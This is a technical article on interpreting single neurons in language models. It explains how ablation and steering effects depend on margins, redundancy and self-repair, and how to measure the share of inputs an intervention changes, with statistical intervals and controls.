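Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, with margins spread evenly between 0 and 3.2 logits. A neuron is active on 50 of them, always at 4, and each unit of activation always adds 0.4 logits to the margin. Setting the neuron to zero therefore lowers the margin by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 logits on those 50 questions. Half of them had a margin below 1.6, so 25 answers flip, or 2.5% of the total. On the other 25 the margin shrinks but the answer stays the same, and on the remaining 950 nothing changes.

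The table compares this with adding a constant to the same neuron.

| Change to the neuron | Questions affected | Shift on those questions | Average shift over all questions | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 50 | −1.6 | −0.08 | 25 |
| Adding −0.2 | 1,000 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 25 |
| Adding −4 | 1,000 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 500 |

The first two rows have the same average shift and the same number of flips, but different answers flip. Adding −0.2 flips the 25 answers on which the model was almost undecided. Only one or two of these are likely to be answers to the 50 questions that activate the neuron. Ablation flips only answers to those 50 questions, including some with margins of 1.5 logits.

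*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an unusually clean example from a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. Some neurons in the model's last layer respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, mean-ablating the neuron or neurons for one cell lowered the logit of that cell's digit by 11.4 and raised the logit for the other cell by 0.66.

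Effects in language models are usually less clear-cut. Arora and colleagues steered a state-capital neuron, but on some inputs the top answer didn't change. The neuron may have been only weakly active on those inputs, the slope may have been small, or the margin may have been too large, and we can't tell which from the unchanged answer alone.

If a neuron has nearly the same activation on every input, ablating it works much like adding a constant. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 such neurons in Qwen3-0.6B while testing ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the margin by 27% on these questions and by 24% on ten new ones. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Typical activations were about 2.5 and varied by about 0.1 between questions,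 so a′ − a was close to zero. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

### Why uncertain answers flip first

Yavuz's second experiment shows how much the original margin matters. It follows up a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character, and tested them on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. At the last token of the prompt, the neurons in each subset were given the activations they take on the first step alone, which in this example has the answer "Simba".

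Changing all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question. In eight of these, changing one neuron was enough. The four answers that never flipped all had original margins of at least 4.6 logits.

In the 28 cases where the answer flipped, Yavuz looked for two subsets with no neuron in common that could each flip it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 logits after seeing some of the results, and the sample is small. The pattern still matches what the formula predicts, because a smaller margin needs a smaller shift, which more combinations of neurons can provide.

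The chosen neurons were also specific to their question. Changing all 12 typically lowered the margin on that question by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, more than enough for a flip. It lowered the margin on the other questions by 9–18%.

Measuring probabilities instead of margins makes the effects look even more uneven. If only two answers are plausible and the first has probability p, a small shift in the margin changes p by

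Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · Δm

A shift of 0.1 logits in the margin changes p by 2.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 but by only 0.1 points at p = 0.99, so the same shift looks 25 times as large when the model is undecided. Zhao and colleagues measured slopes in probability and found them about five times as large when the prompt contained worked examples. This may be partly because the examples made the model assign more probability to the answer options.

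### Opposite effects in different contexts

A neuron that favours plural verbs helps the model choose the correct verb after "The teachers" but makes an error more likely after "The teacher". Suppose its activation is 4 in both cases, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 logits to "are" relative to "is". Ablating the neuron then lowers the correct verb's margin by 1.6 logits in plural sentences and raises it by 1.6 in singular ones. The average effect over an equal mix of the two is zero, even though the neuron affects every sentence.

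Zhao and colleagues found that, on a task that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the slope for "yes" had the opposite sign to the slope for "no" for 97% of neurons. Most of this opposition probably arises because one answer can hardly gain probability unless the other loses it. Raising the activation of almost any of these neurons will therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, depending on which answer is correct.

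Later layers can also change the sign of the effect. Suppose the steered neuron feeds the gate of a later neuron whose second factor is 2 in ordinary prose and −2 in code. If the gate is already well open, raising its input by 1 raises the later neuron's activation by about 2 in prose and lowers it by about 2 in code. The later neuron's contribution therefore changes in opposite directions, even though the steered neuron adds the same vector to the stream in both cases.

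When changing a neuron helps on some inputs and hurts on others, average margin and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), ablating some neurons raised the average margin of the correct sum but lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to ablation strongly boosting the correct answer on some prompts and having no effect on others. That explains the higher average, but accuracy can fall only if a competing answer overtakes the correct one on some prompts. For example, if the margin rises by 1 on 80 sums and falls by 2 on 20, the average rises by 0.4. If ten of those 20 were correct by a margin of less than 2, and no wrong answers become correct, accuracy falls by ten percentage points.

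### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Several neurons often make the same words more likely, so removing one of them may change very little. In a November 2026 study, Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They call these groups communities.

They ran the model on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, they gave every neuron the score

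|a · ∂ log p(v)/∂a|

where v is the model's most probable next token, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then built a graph that links two neurons if both score highly on the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm divided the graph into communities at six levels of detail, and the researchers kept those with up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which scored highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

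Another ten million prompts served to test the communities. The tests use KL divergence, which measures how far the altered next-token probabilities q lie from the original ones p:

KL = Σ_v p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

It is zero when the two distributions are equal. Each test sets different neurons to zero in some or all of the layers where the community has neurons.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL needed to pass |
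|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The third test is there because any community would look sufficient in layers that hardly matter for the prediction.

One community of neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues studied six of these neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, its top choice is "crucial", with a probability of 33%.

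On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median KL of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a median KL of just 0.053. Keeping only the four always-on neurons gave 3.15, which is lower than the KL from removing the six alone. The other neurons in those layers therefore probably push towards words like "crucial", and the six normally outweigh them.

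Removing the six neurons has almost no effect on some common expressions, such as "to give you an example". The rest of the phrase presumably makes "example" so likely that the model doesn't need these neurons to rule out words that begin with a consonant.

To find out how the six work together, the researchers used 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests. They first removed the other MLP neurons in the six layers, again keeping the always-on ones, and then removed every possible subset of the six.

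| Community neurons kept | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Neuron 11888 of layer 14 and neuron 3846 of layer 5 | 0.07 |
| Neuron 3846 of layer 5 and neuron 14182 of layer 12 | about 0.2 |
| Neuron 11888 of layer 14 alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 produces most of the effect when all the other neurons in the set are removed, but removing only neuron 11888 changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

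Removing one neuron can produce only a small KL even if that neuron contributed substantially and the others didn't increase their output. Suppose that each of six neurons adds 2 logits to the margin of vowel words over other words, while the rest of the model subtracts 5, leaving a margin of 7. Removing the neurons one after another reduces the margin to 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, and raises the KL to 0.004, 0.04, 0.3, 1.3, 3.0 and 5.0. Each removal lowers the margin by the same amount, but the first barely affects the probabilities because the model was almost certain of a vowel word. The real neurons contribute unequally, and measuring the margin as well as KL would show how much each one adds.

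Another community, made up of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, copies names from earlier in the prompt. Removing all seven stops the model from repeating the file name "Delta.exe", for example. In the same kind of subset test, removing only neuron 6134 of layer 23 raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. Both communities pass the same three tests as groups, but only this one has a single neuron that is essential to the group. Most other neurons in the same layers were already set to zero during these removals, so the exact figures may not apply to the intact model.

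### How much the communities explain

On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. When only communities of 16 or fewer neurons were counted, the share was 6.7% for a single layer. A prompt counts if a community accounts for the contribution of the MLP neurons in the tested layers, which may be a small part of how the model makes its prediction.

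As a random baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. In a separate run with one million prompts, coverage was about 3% for the shuffled communities and about 10% for the real ones. The grouping clearly matters, but random groups of the same neurons still achieve almost a third of the coverage.

Of the communities that a language model classified, about 42% complete common phrases and another 20% mainly suppress or promote particular words. Grammar communities make up 3% of the total but account for 15% of the prompts that the classified communities explain, because a rule such as the one for "an" applies often. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

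They also stress that the other 90% of prompts may still depend on small groups of neurons. The method can miss a group if the behaviour is rare in the data, if the attribution scores are misleading, or if the clustering splits the group. It examines only the last token, so it can't find groups that work across several tokens. It also assigns each neuron to only one community at each level of detail, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms.

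### When other components respond

Later components sometimes change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the damage, which researchers call self-repair. This differs from redundant voting, which doesn't require any neuron to react to the loss of another. An early study of self-repair, *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablated whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined individual attention heads on ordinary text and found the repair imperfect and noisy.

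*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong case in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads help the model name the person who receives something in a sentence. Ablating all three lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Attention heads are much larger units than neurons, but the argument does not depend on their size.

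A small example shows why such backups are hard to find. Suppose two neurons A and B both have an activation of 1, and the margin is

m = A + ReLU(B − 2A)

In the intact model, the second term is 0 and the margin is 1. Ablating A leaves the margin at 1 because the second term rises to 1. Ablating B also leaves it at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. Gradient attribution gives A full credit for the margin, while ablating A alone suggests that it does nothing. Both methods give B a score of zero, as they would a neuron with no connection to the answer.

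Gong and colleagues prove that activations, gradients and single ablations in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They compare the effect of ablating each candidate before and after removing the main components. In the example, B's effect grows from 0 to 1, while an irrelevant neuron's effect stays at 0. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

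*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a different explanation, based partly on MLP neurons. They argue that the compensating units, or "counterweights", already oppose the main neuron's signal before the ablation, so weakening that signal also weakens the opposition.

This was tested on four models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each statement was paired with another that differed only in the fact asserted. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, giving one neuron the activation it takes on the paired statement reduced the margin by 53% despite the counterweights, which is a very large effect for a single neuron.

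In Gemma 2 9B, two neurons carried the main signal, and a later neuron contributed a combined −2.1 logits to the margin across a true statement and its false partner. As the researchers moved the two main neurons further from their normal activations, the later neuron's contribution rose to +3.9. Whether the later neuron pushes the model toward or away from the correct answer therefore depends on the activations of the two earlier neurons.

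While the main neurons stayed within their normal range, the contributions of most later units changed roughly linearly. Of 81 later units, 52 counteracted the main signal and 16 moved in the same direction as it. Ahmad and colleagues chose these units because their write directions favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may be quite different among other neurons. The evidence also comes from only one task, which has a one-word answer. For this task, it is more plausible that later units continuously counteract the main signal than that they suddenly switch on to compensate for a change, but normally inactive backups could still exist elsewhere.

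Ablation also has uneven effects because the size of the change, relative to the difference in activation between a true statement and its false partner, varies from pair to pair. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement changes it by 1.5 times the difference between the two. If the activation on the false partner is 2.5 instead, the same ablation still lowers the activation by 3, but this is now six times the difference.

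### What a null result leaves open

If ablating one neuron changes nothing, the tested outputs don't depend on that neuron while the rest of the model is intact. The neuron may still have a role, because it may be inactive on the test inputs, or the replacement value may be close to the original, as with the capital questions. Recording a′ − a for each input takes no extra runs and can rule out both explanations. Recording the margin shows whether the neuron has an effect too small to flip the answer or visibly change the probabilities.

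Redundancy needs a different test, which compares ablating one unit with removing the feature from the whole layer's output. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a model with a special kind of feed-forward layer, where one unit distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating what that unit writes changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. Removing the whole function-word direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. This suggests that the model relied on the information but that many units carried it.

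If a neuron is suspected of sharing a role with others, one can ablate the others first and then measure how much further the margin falls when the candidate is also ablated. If the margin doesn't fall further on inputs that activate the candidate, that is much stronger evidence against a role than ablating the candidate alone would give, although an unknown backup neuron could still be masking its effect.

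Even if ablating a neuron has no effect, that also doesn't rule out control through a larger change to its activation, which the arithmetic neuron needs. Raising neuron 11888's activation after "a" might make the model favour words that begin with a vowel. Trying this would test control directly instead of inferring it from ablation.

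## Measuring how many inputs the intervention changes

The per-input effect of an intervention is the difference between the model's outputs with and without it on the same input. We can measure this by running the model both ways, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and go without it. Even the average effect for patients who share certain characteristics isn't the effect on any one of them, as Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*. In a language model, the activations and output scores are deterministic for a fixed input and intervention, as Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The remaining uncertainty is whether the tested inputs are typical of all the others.

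### Per-input, average and group effects

Let m(x) be the margin between two answers on input x, and m′(x) the same margin after the change to the neuron. Then

per-input effect: d(x) = m′(x) − m(x)

average effect: D = (1/n) Σ d(x), over all n inputs

group effect: D_G = the average of d(x) over the inputs in group G

share flipped: F = the share of inputs on which the top answer changes

The average effect is the sum of the group effects, each multiplied by the group's share of the inputs. Very different patterns of group effects can therefore have the same average.

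| Effect on the margin, in logits | Average | Standard deviation | Inputs that shift by at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.04 on every input | 0.04 | 0 | 0% |
| +1.0 on 4% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.04 | 0.20 | 4% |
| +1.0 on 52%, −1.0 on 48% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 100% |
| +1.0 on half, −1.0 on the other half | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |

If ablating a neuron corrects 10 out of 100 answers and makes 10 others wrong, accuracy stays the same although 20% of the answers have changed. It's therefore best to count the corrected answers and the newly wrong ones separately.

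Some behaviours, such as replying in Chinese, show only in the written answer, so the per-input effect is 1 if the behaviour appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if nothing changes. Random sampling of tokens can produce such changes even without the intervention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids this by always choosing the most probable token, and also runs the steering code at a dose of zero to check that the set-up alone doesn't alter the answers. If the model has to sample, running the unaltered model twice shows how many answers differ by chance.

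### Stating the population and looking for groups

A flip rate has no clear meaning without a stated population of inputs. "Questions about the capitals of US states", "questions about capitals" and "questions people ask a chatbot" are different populations. Asiaee recommends declaring which inputs and interventions a reported average covers, then drawing the test cases from them at random.

After the paired runs, a histogram of d(x) shows most of what the average hides. A uniform effect shifts the whole distribution to one side, while a subpopulation effect leaves a large peak at zero and a small cluster away from it. The score needs to record effects in both directions. For example, Asiaee limits a patching score to the range from 0 to 1, so an input counts as zero if patching moves its margin the wrong way. A range from −1 to 1 would distinguish such inputs from those with no effect.

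If there is a cluster, the next step is to find out what its inputs have in common. For example, Arora and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. Neuron 11237 of layer 28 had an average score of 3.67% on sums ending in 2 and 0.00% on the others. Since a tenth of the sums end in 2, its average over the whole set is about 0.37%. These scores are estimates rather than measured effects, but the effects of an intervention can also be concentrated in inputs that share a property.

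The researchers also searched for neurons that depended on the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should matter little for writing a decimal number. They found nothing much better than chance. This is a useful control, because a search prone to finding spurious groups would have found some for these divisors too.

Such controls matter because people and algorithms readily find groups in noise. A clustering algorithm divides inputs into groups even if all the inputs behave alike. Bi and colleagues warn that testing groups on the data used to find them overstates the evidence. Suppose someone tests whether the effect varies with each of 20 independent input properties, such as length, topic and the presence of a date. Even if none of them matters, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test.

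The usual method is to look for groups of responsive inputs in one half of the data and test them on the other half. This works poorly for rare groups. If only two of 50 prompts respond, a random split into equal halves puts both in the same half 49% of the time, so the group is either missed or can't be tested. It is better to use the two prompts to form a hypothesis, then test it on new prompts. If both mention a date, for instance, the next test could use 100 new questions with dates and 100 without.

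### Comparing the neuron with others

A large change to almost any neuron may disturb some answers, so the experiment should compare the candidate neuron with others in the same layer that are active about as often, changing each by the same amount relative to the residual stream. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons throughout the field. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to social scenes.

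Simply ranking a neuron against B comparison neurons can't give a p-value below 1/(B+1), so at least 20 comparison neurons are needed to get below 0.05. Liu's tests of the arithmetic and language neurons used only ten comparison neurons each, so their p-values can't go below about 0.09.

Random neurons may also be too easy a comparison. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with steering vectors, which are directions added to the residual stream. They chose the task, layer and strength on separate data, then tested on 64 new prompts per model. All the vectors for a model had the same length. The table scales gains in margin so that 1 is the average gain from replacing the activations at the chosen layer and all later ones with those from a correctly prompted run.

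| | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the task | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Random vector and three vectors from related data or another task | −0.32 to 0.09 | 0.18 (random), 0.61 to 0.67 (others) |

Only the task vector worked in Llama, but in Qwen three vectors built for comparison worked at least as well as the task vector. Qwen's task vector would have looked fairly specific if it had been compared only with the random vector. Comparisons for neurons should therefore include some neurons that scored highly for related behaviours.

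The best score among many candidates is partly luck, so the winner needs to be tested again on new questions. This applies to sweeps like the one in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which changed single coordinates of the attention and MLP outputs in Llama 2 7B on yes-or-no questions. Some changes helped, others hurt, and changing a single coordinate could do better than steering a whole block. If the scores have to come from the sweep itself, Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 50 candidates, each 95% interval becomes a 99.9% interval.

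### Intervals and the problem of rare responses

For a share, such as the share of answers flipped, an exact binomial interval is easy to calculate. For an average score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

D ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the permitted error, 0.05 for a 95% interval. With 50 inputs, the interval extends 0.19 to either side, and getting this down to 0.05 takes 738 inputs. For scores between −1 and 1, the width doubles.

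The formula assumes that n was fixed in advance. Someone who checks the result after every few prompts and stops when it looks good needs a wider interval. Asiaee gives a simple interval that stays valid under constant checking, and at 50 inputs it extends 0.35 on either side of the estimate. A method that takes the observed variance into account needs far fewer prompts. It needed 102 to show that a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small recovered at least 90% of a behaviour, compared with 1,875 for the simple version.

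Shih and colleagues used a bootstrap instead. It repeatedly resamples the prompts with replacement, keeping the two runs on each prompt together, and measures how much the average effect varies. This works well for common effects but can fail badly for rare ones. If none of the original prompts responded, every resampled set also has an average effect of zero, so the interval has zero width.

To see how misleading that is, suppose a share p of the population responds to the intervention. The chance that n random prompts include no responders is

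(1 − p)^n

For a share of 4% and 50 prompts, this is 0.96^50, or 13%. About one in eight such experiments would therefore find no effect at all, however strong the effect is on the inputs that respond. Turning the calculation around gives the highest share that is still compatible with seeing no response, at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Random prompts | Chance of missing all responders if 4% respond | The same if 1% respond | Highest rate compatible with no response |
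|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 61% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | less than 0.001% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% | 0.3% |

If the intervention changes none of the answers to 50 prompts, it could still change up to about 6% of answers overall. At that rate, a product that answers a million questions a day would give 60,000 changed answers daily.

If the intervention affects 4% of inputs, 74 prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one affected input. But one isn't enough to find out what the affected inputs have in common. Having a similar chance of including ten takes about 400 prompts.

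The average effect is a poor way to detect such groups. If two of 50 prompts shift by a full logit and the others don't move, the average is 0.04, with an ordinary 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.09. Because the interval includes zero, someone who reported only the average might conclude that the neuron had no effect, even though the two prompts would be obvious on the histogram.

### Fifty questions about state capitals

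Arora and colleagues chose their state-capital neuron, neuron 8079 of layer 23, from their analysis of the question about Dallas. It had the highest attribution score of the four neurons they picked out whose descriptions mentioned capitals. They then tested whether it played the same role in all 50 of their questions.

Every question followed the pattern of the one about Dallas, with an empty system message and a model reply that already began with "Answer:". The researchers scaled the neuron by nine factors, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged and serves as the baseline.

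The top answer switched to the state "in a majority of examples". This is a strong result for a single neuron, especially one chosen using only one question. The effect is also specific, because the state is the intermediate step of the reasoning rather than an unrelated word.

"A majority" of 50 could be anything from 26 to 49 if at least one answer did not flip. If the questions are treated as a random sample, 26 flips would give a 95% interval of 37% to 66% for similar questions, and 49 would give 89% to almost 100%. The count also depends on whether it includes flips at any of the nine factors or only at a single one. Some answers might flip only at 0 and others already at 0.5, so the share that flips at some factor is at least as high as the share at any fixed factor. The share at a fixed factor is more relevant to someone using the neuron, because they would have to choose a factor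 in advance.

Arora and colleagues don't report the same scaling for random neurons in the layer. The set doesn't include other wordings, capitals of countries, or one-step questions such as "What is the capital of Texas?". The result therefore applies to two-step questions about US states in one format.

### One coordinate and ambiguous questions

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, tried to make models abstain on ambiguous questions by asking for clarification or declining to answer. One of their two datasets, SituatedQA, contains questions that lack a time or place, such as "Who was the president in 1989?". In this study, "neuron" means a coordinate of the residual stream at layer 14, not an MLP neuron.

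To find neurons that encode ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues averaged the hidden state over a question's tokens and trained a probe to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. They then added noise to the coordinates with the largest weights and measured how much the probe's accuracy fell. In Gemma 7B IT, this pointed to a single coordinate, number 1995. A new probe that used only this coordinate was 96.9% accurate on SituatedQA, compared with 97.1% for a probe that used all coordinates.

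They built a steering vector from the model's hidden states on 100 questions where it had abstained and 100 clear ones. To steer a single coordinate, they set all the other entries of the vector to zero. They tested each version on 500 ambiguous questions that the model had originally answered directly, so the abstention rate without steering is 0%. GPT-4.1 judged whether the steered answers were abstentions.

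| Abstention on SituatedQA | Gemma 7B IT | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected coordinates only | 11.6% (one) | 23.8% (one) | 50.4% (three) |
| Top 50 coordinates | 16.0% | 32.8% | 62.6% |
| Top 100 coordinates | 17.6% | 35.4% | 74.0% |
| All coordinates | 56.8% | 73.6% | 93.2% |

In Gemma, one coordinate changed the answers to 58 questions and the whole vector changed 284. The 95% intervals are about 9–15% and 52–61%, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But setting the other entries to zero also shortens the vector, so part of the gap may come from the smaller push. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the gain per coordinate, which is much higher for the single coordinate. This measures efficiency, but someone who needs the model to abstain would care more about the 442 questions it still answered directly.

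The 0% baseline also overstates the effect over all ambiguous questions, because it excludes those on which the model already abstained. On a separate set of questions where the model already abstained, steering the single coordinate removed the abstention in 4.2% of cases. If Gemma normally abstains on half of all ambiguous questions, steering would add abstentions on 5.8% of all ambiguous questions and remove them on 2.1%, for a net gain of 3.7 percentage points. If it normally abstains on 73%, the gains and losses would cancel.

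When Zhang and colleagues reversed the vector, steering the single coordinate turned 16.6% of abstentions into direct answers. This suggests that steering works in both directions, but the two tests used different questions, so they don't show that the response to the same question can be steered either way.

The coordinate's connection to ambiguity is less clear. In one of the study's examples, Gemma was asked about the current prime minister of Iraq. It gave a name before steering, but after steering it replied that it had no access to real-time information. Under the judge's instructions, this counts as an acceptable abstention, but the model didn't ask what the question meant. A general tendency towards disclaimers could produce the same result. Comparing the effects of steering on ambiguous and clear questions would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues didn't steer the model on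 clear questions. They only checked how often a classifier based on the coordinate mistook clear questions from another dataset for ambiguous ones. For Gemma, this happened about 11% of the time.

The probe may also have picked up the length of the question. The clear questions were longer because they were made by adding a time or place to ambiguous ones. Some outlier dimensions of the residual stream have a huge value at the first token and small values elsewhere, so their average over the tokens falls as the text gets longer. For example, a value of 1,000 at the first token would add 100 to the average over 10 tokens but about 71 to the average over 14. Probing clear and ambiguous questions of equal length would test this.

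### Prompts that exaggerate the reach

Both experiments used a narrow range of prompts, which can make an effect look more general than it is. A template fixes details such as the words before the answer, the order of the options and the form of the reply. If the intervention depends on any of these, it will seem to work on every prompt from that template but may fail on prompts from another.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested steering vectors in four models. The models chose A, B or C to judge whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. With the lettering used to build the vectors, steering moved the margin towards the intended judgment by 4.63. The researchers then kept the same vectors but tried the five other ways of assigning the letters to the judgments. The effect on the intended judgment fell to between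 −0.97 and 2.18, while the original letters still gained between 3.00 and 4.13. Across all six letterings, the average effect on the judgment was about 1.0.

The 95% interval for the original lettering, 4.59 to 4.67, was narrow because the test set was large, but it applied only to new situations with the same lettering. Similarly, testing a neuron on a thousand questions that all end with "Answer:" can't show what it does in ordinary conversation.

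Even when a test uses several templates, prompts from the same one tend to respond alike and so carry less information than independent prompts. With k prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their effects, n prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fifty prompts from five templates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about nine. The calculation of what 50 prompts can miss would be far too optimistic for such a set. Gao and colleagues allow for a similar problem by resampling whole groups of related situations when they compute their intervals.

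Choosing prompts because they strongly activate the neuron also inflates its reach. Suppose ablation flips 60% of the answers among the 1% of inputs that activate a neuron most. It flips 10% among the next 9% and none among the rest, where the neuron is inactive. The share for the whole population is

0.01 × 60% + 0.09 × 10% = 1.5%

Testing only the most active inputs would give an estimate that the intervention changes 60% of inputs. Pooling 100 prompts from each of the three bands would give 23%, which is still 15 times too high.

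Testing many high-activation prompts is sensible as long as the final figure weights each activation band properly. Asiaee uses such weights when an experiment concentrates on interventions that are likely to fail. In his tests, this approach was better for finding failures than for confirming an explanation's accuracy. An experiment that ablates or scales the neuron can skip inputs where the neuron stays at zero, but one that adds a constant can miss most of the effect if it skips them.

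### What "can flip", "contributes to" and "controls" require

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed as one of four basic ways explanations fail. Claims about single neurons are prone to this mismatch because the same few verbs are used to describe very different results. The table gives a reasonable minimum for each wording.

| Claim about the neuron | Evidence it needs |
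|---|---|
| It can flip the answer | A repeatable flip at a stated dose, which comparison neurons don't cause at the same dose |
| It contributes to the behaviour | Ablation from normal activations weakens the behaviour on average or in a group named beforehand, with an interval that excludes zero |
| It controls the behaviour | A fixed rule for the dose produces the intended change on nearly all inputs from a stated population, in several formats and in both directions |
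| The model uses it to represent something | Later steps of the computation treat the altered activation as a different value of that thing |

A single prompt can show that a neuron can flip an answer, but not how often it does. The state-capital neuron clearly meets this standard, except that comparison neurons are missing. Flips at a factor of 0 also show that the neuron contributes to naming the capital. Coordinate 1995 in Gemma can make the model abstain, but the success rate is 11.6%, so saying that the coordinate controls abstention would be misleading.

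It's best to decide what share of inputs counts as "nearly all" before running the test. Showing with 95% confidence that a change works on at least 90% of a population requires 29 successes in 29 random prompts, or 45 in 46. Because so few prompts are needed, there is little excuse for basing a claim of control on a dozen hand-picked ones.

Showing that a model uses a neuron to represent something requires a different kind of evidence from a higher flip rate. Shih and colleagues provide an example. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Then they altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next step correctly applied the move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases. Edits of the same kind in random directions produced this result in about 2% of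 cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit had not simply inserted a fixed answer.

The steering vectors tested for translation and verb tense did not behave like this. Replacing the activation at the chosen layer with the one from a correctly prompted run had less than 2% of the reference effect. The vectors worked only because they were much longer than the natural difference between the two runs, 26 times as long in Llama and 77 times in Qwen. For a neuron, a quick first check is whether the effective dose keeps its activation within the range it reaches on ordinary text.

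## Testing for damage to unrelated behaviour

Even when changing a neuron reliably steers the intended behaviour, it may also disturb other behaviours the neuron contributes to. A test for this damage can start from the neuron's record, the list of concepts found by sampling its whole activation range. The test uses a separate set of inputs for each concept, plus random text to cover whatever the record missed. The table shows such a test for ablating the imaginary verb-agreement neuron.

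| Inputs | Share of the neuron's activation mass | Comparison with and without the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subjects before their verbs | 46% (the target) | Margin of "are" over "is" |
| Computer code | 15% (closing brackets) | Share of brackets closed correctly |
| Collective nouns such as "team" | 11% | Margin of "is" over "are" |
| Passages with unexplained activations | 28% | KL divergence at each token |
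| Random text from all four corpora | All of it | KL divergence and perplexity |

The test prompts must give each behaviour a chance to appear. A problem with brackets, for example, won't show up in prose. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) therefore used six kinds of prompt in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, including ambiguous requests, coding problems and creative writing. They used steering vectors to steer about 50 behaviours in each of three models, and a judge model scored the answers for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

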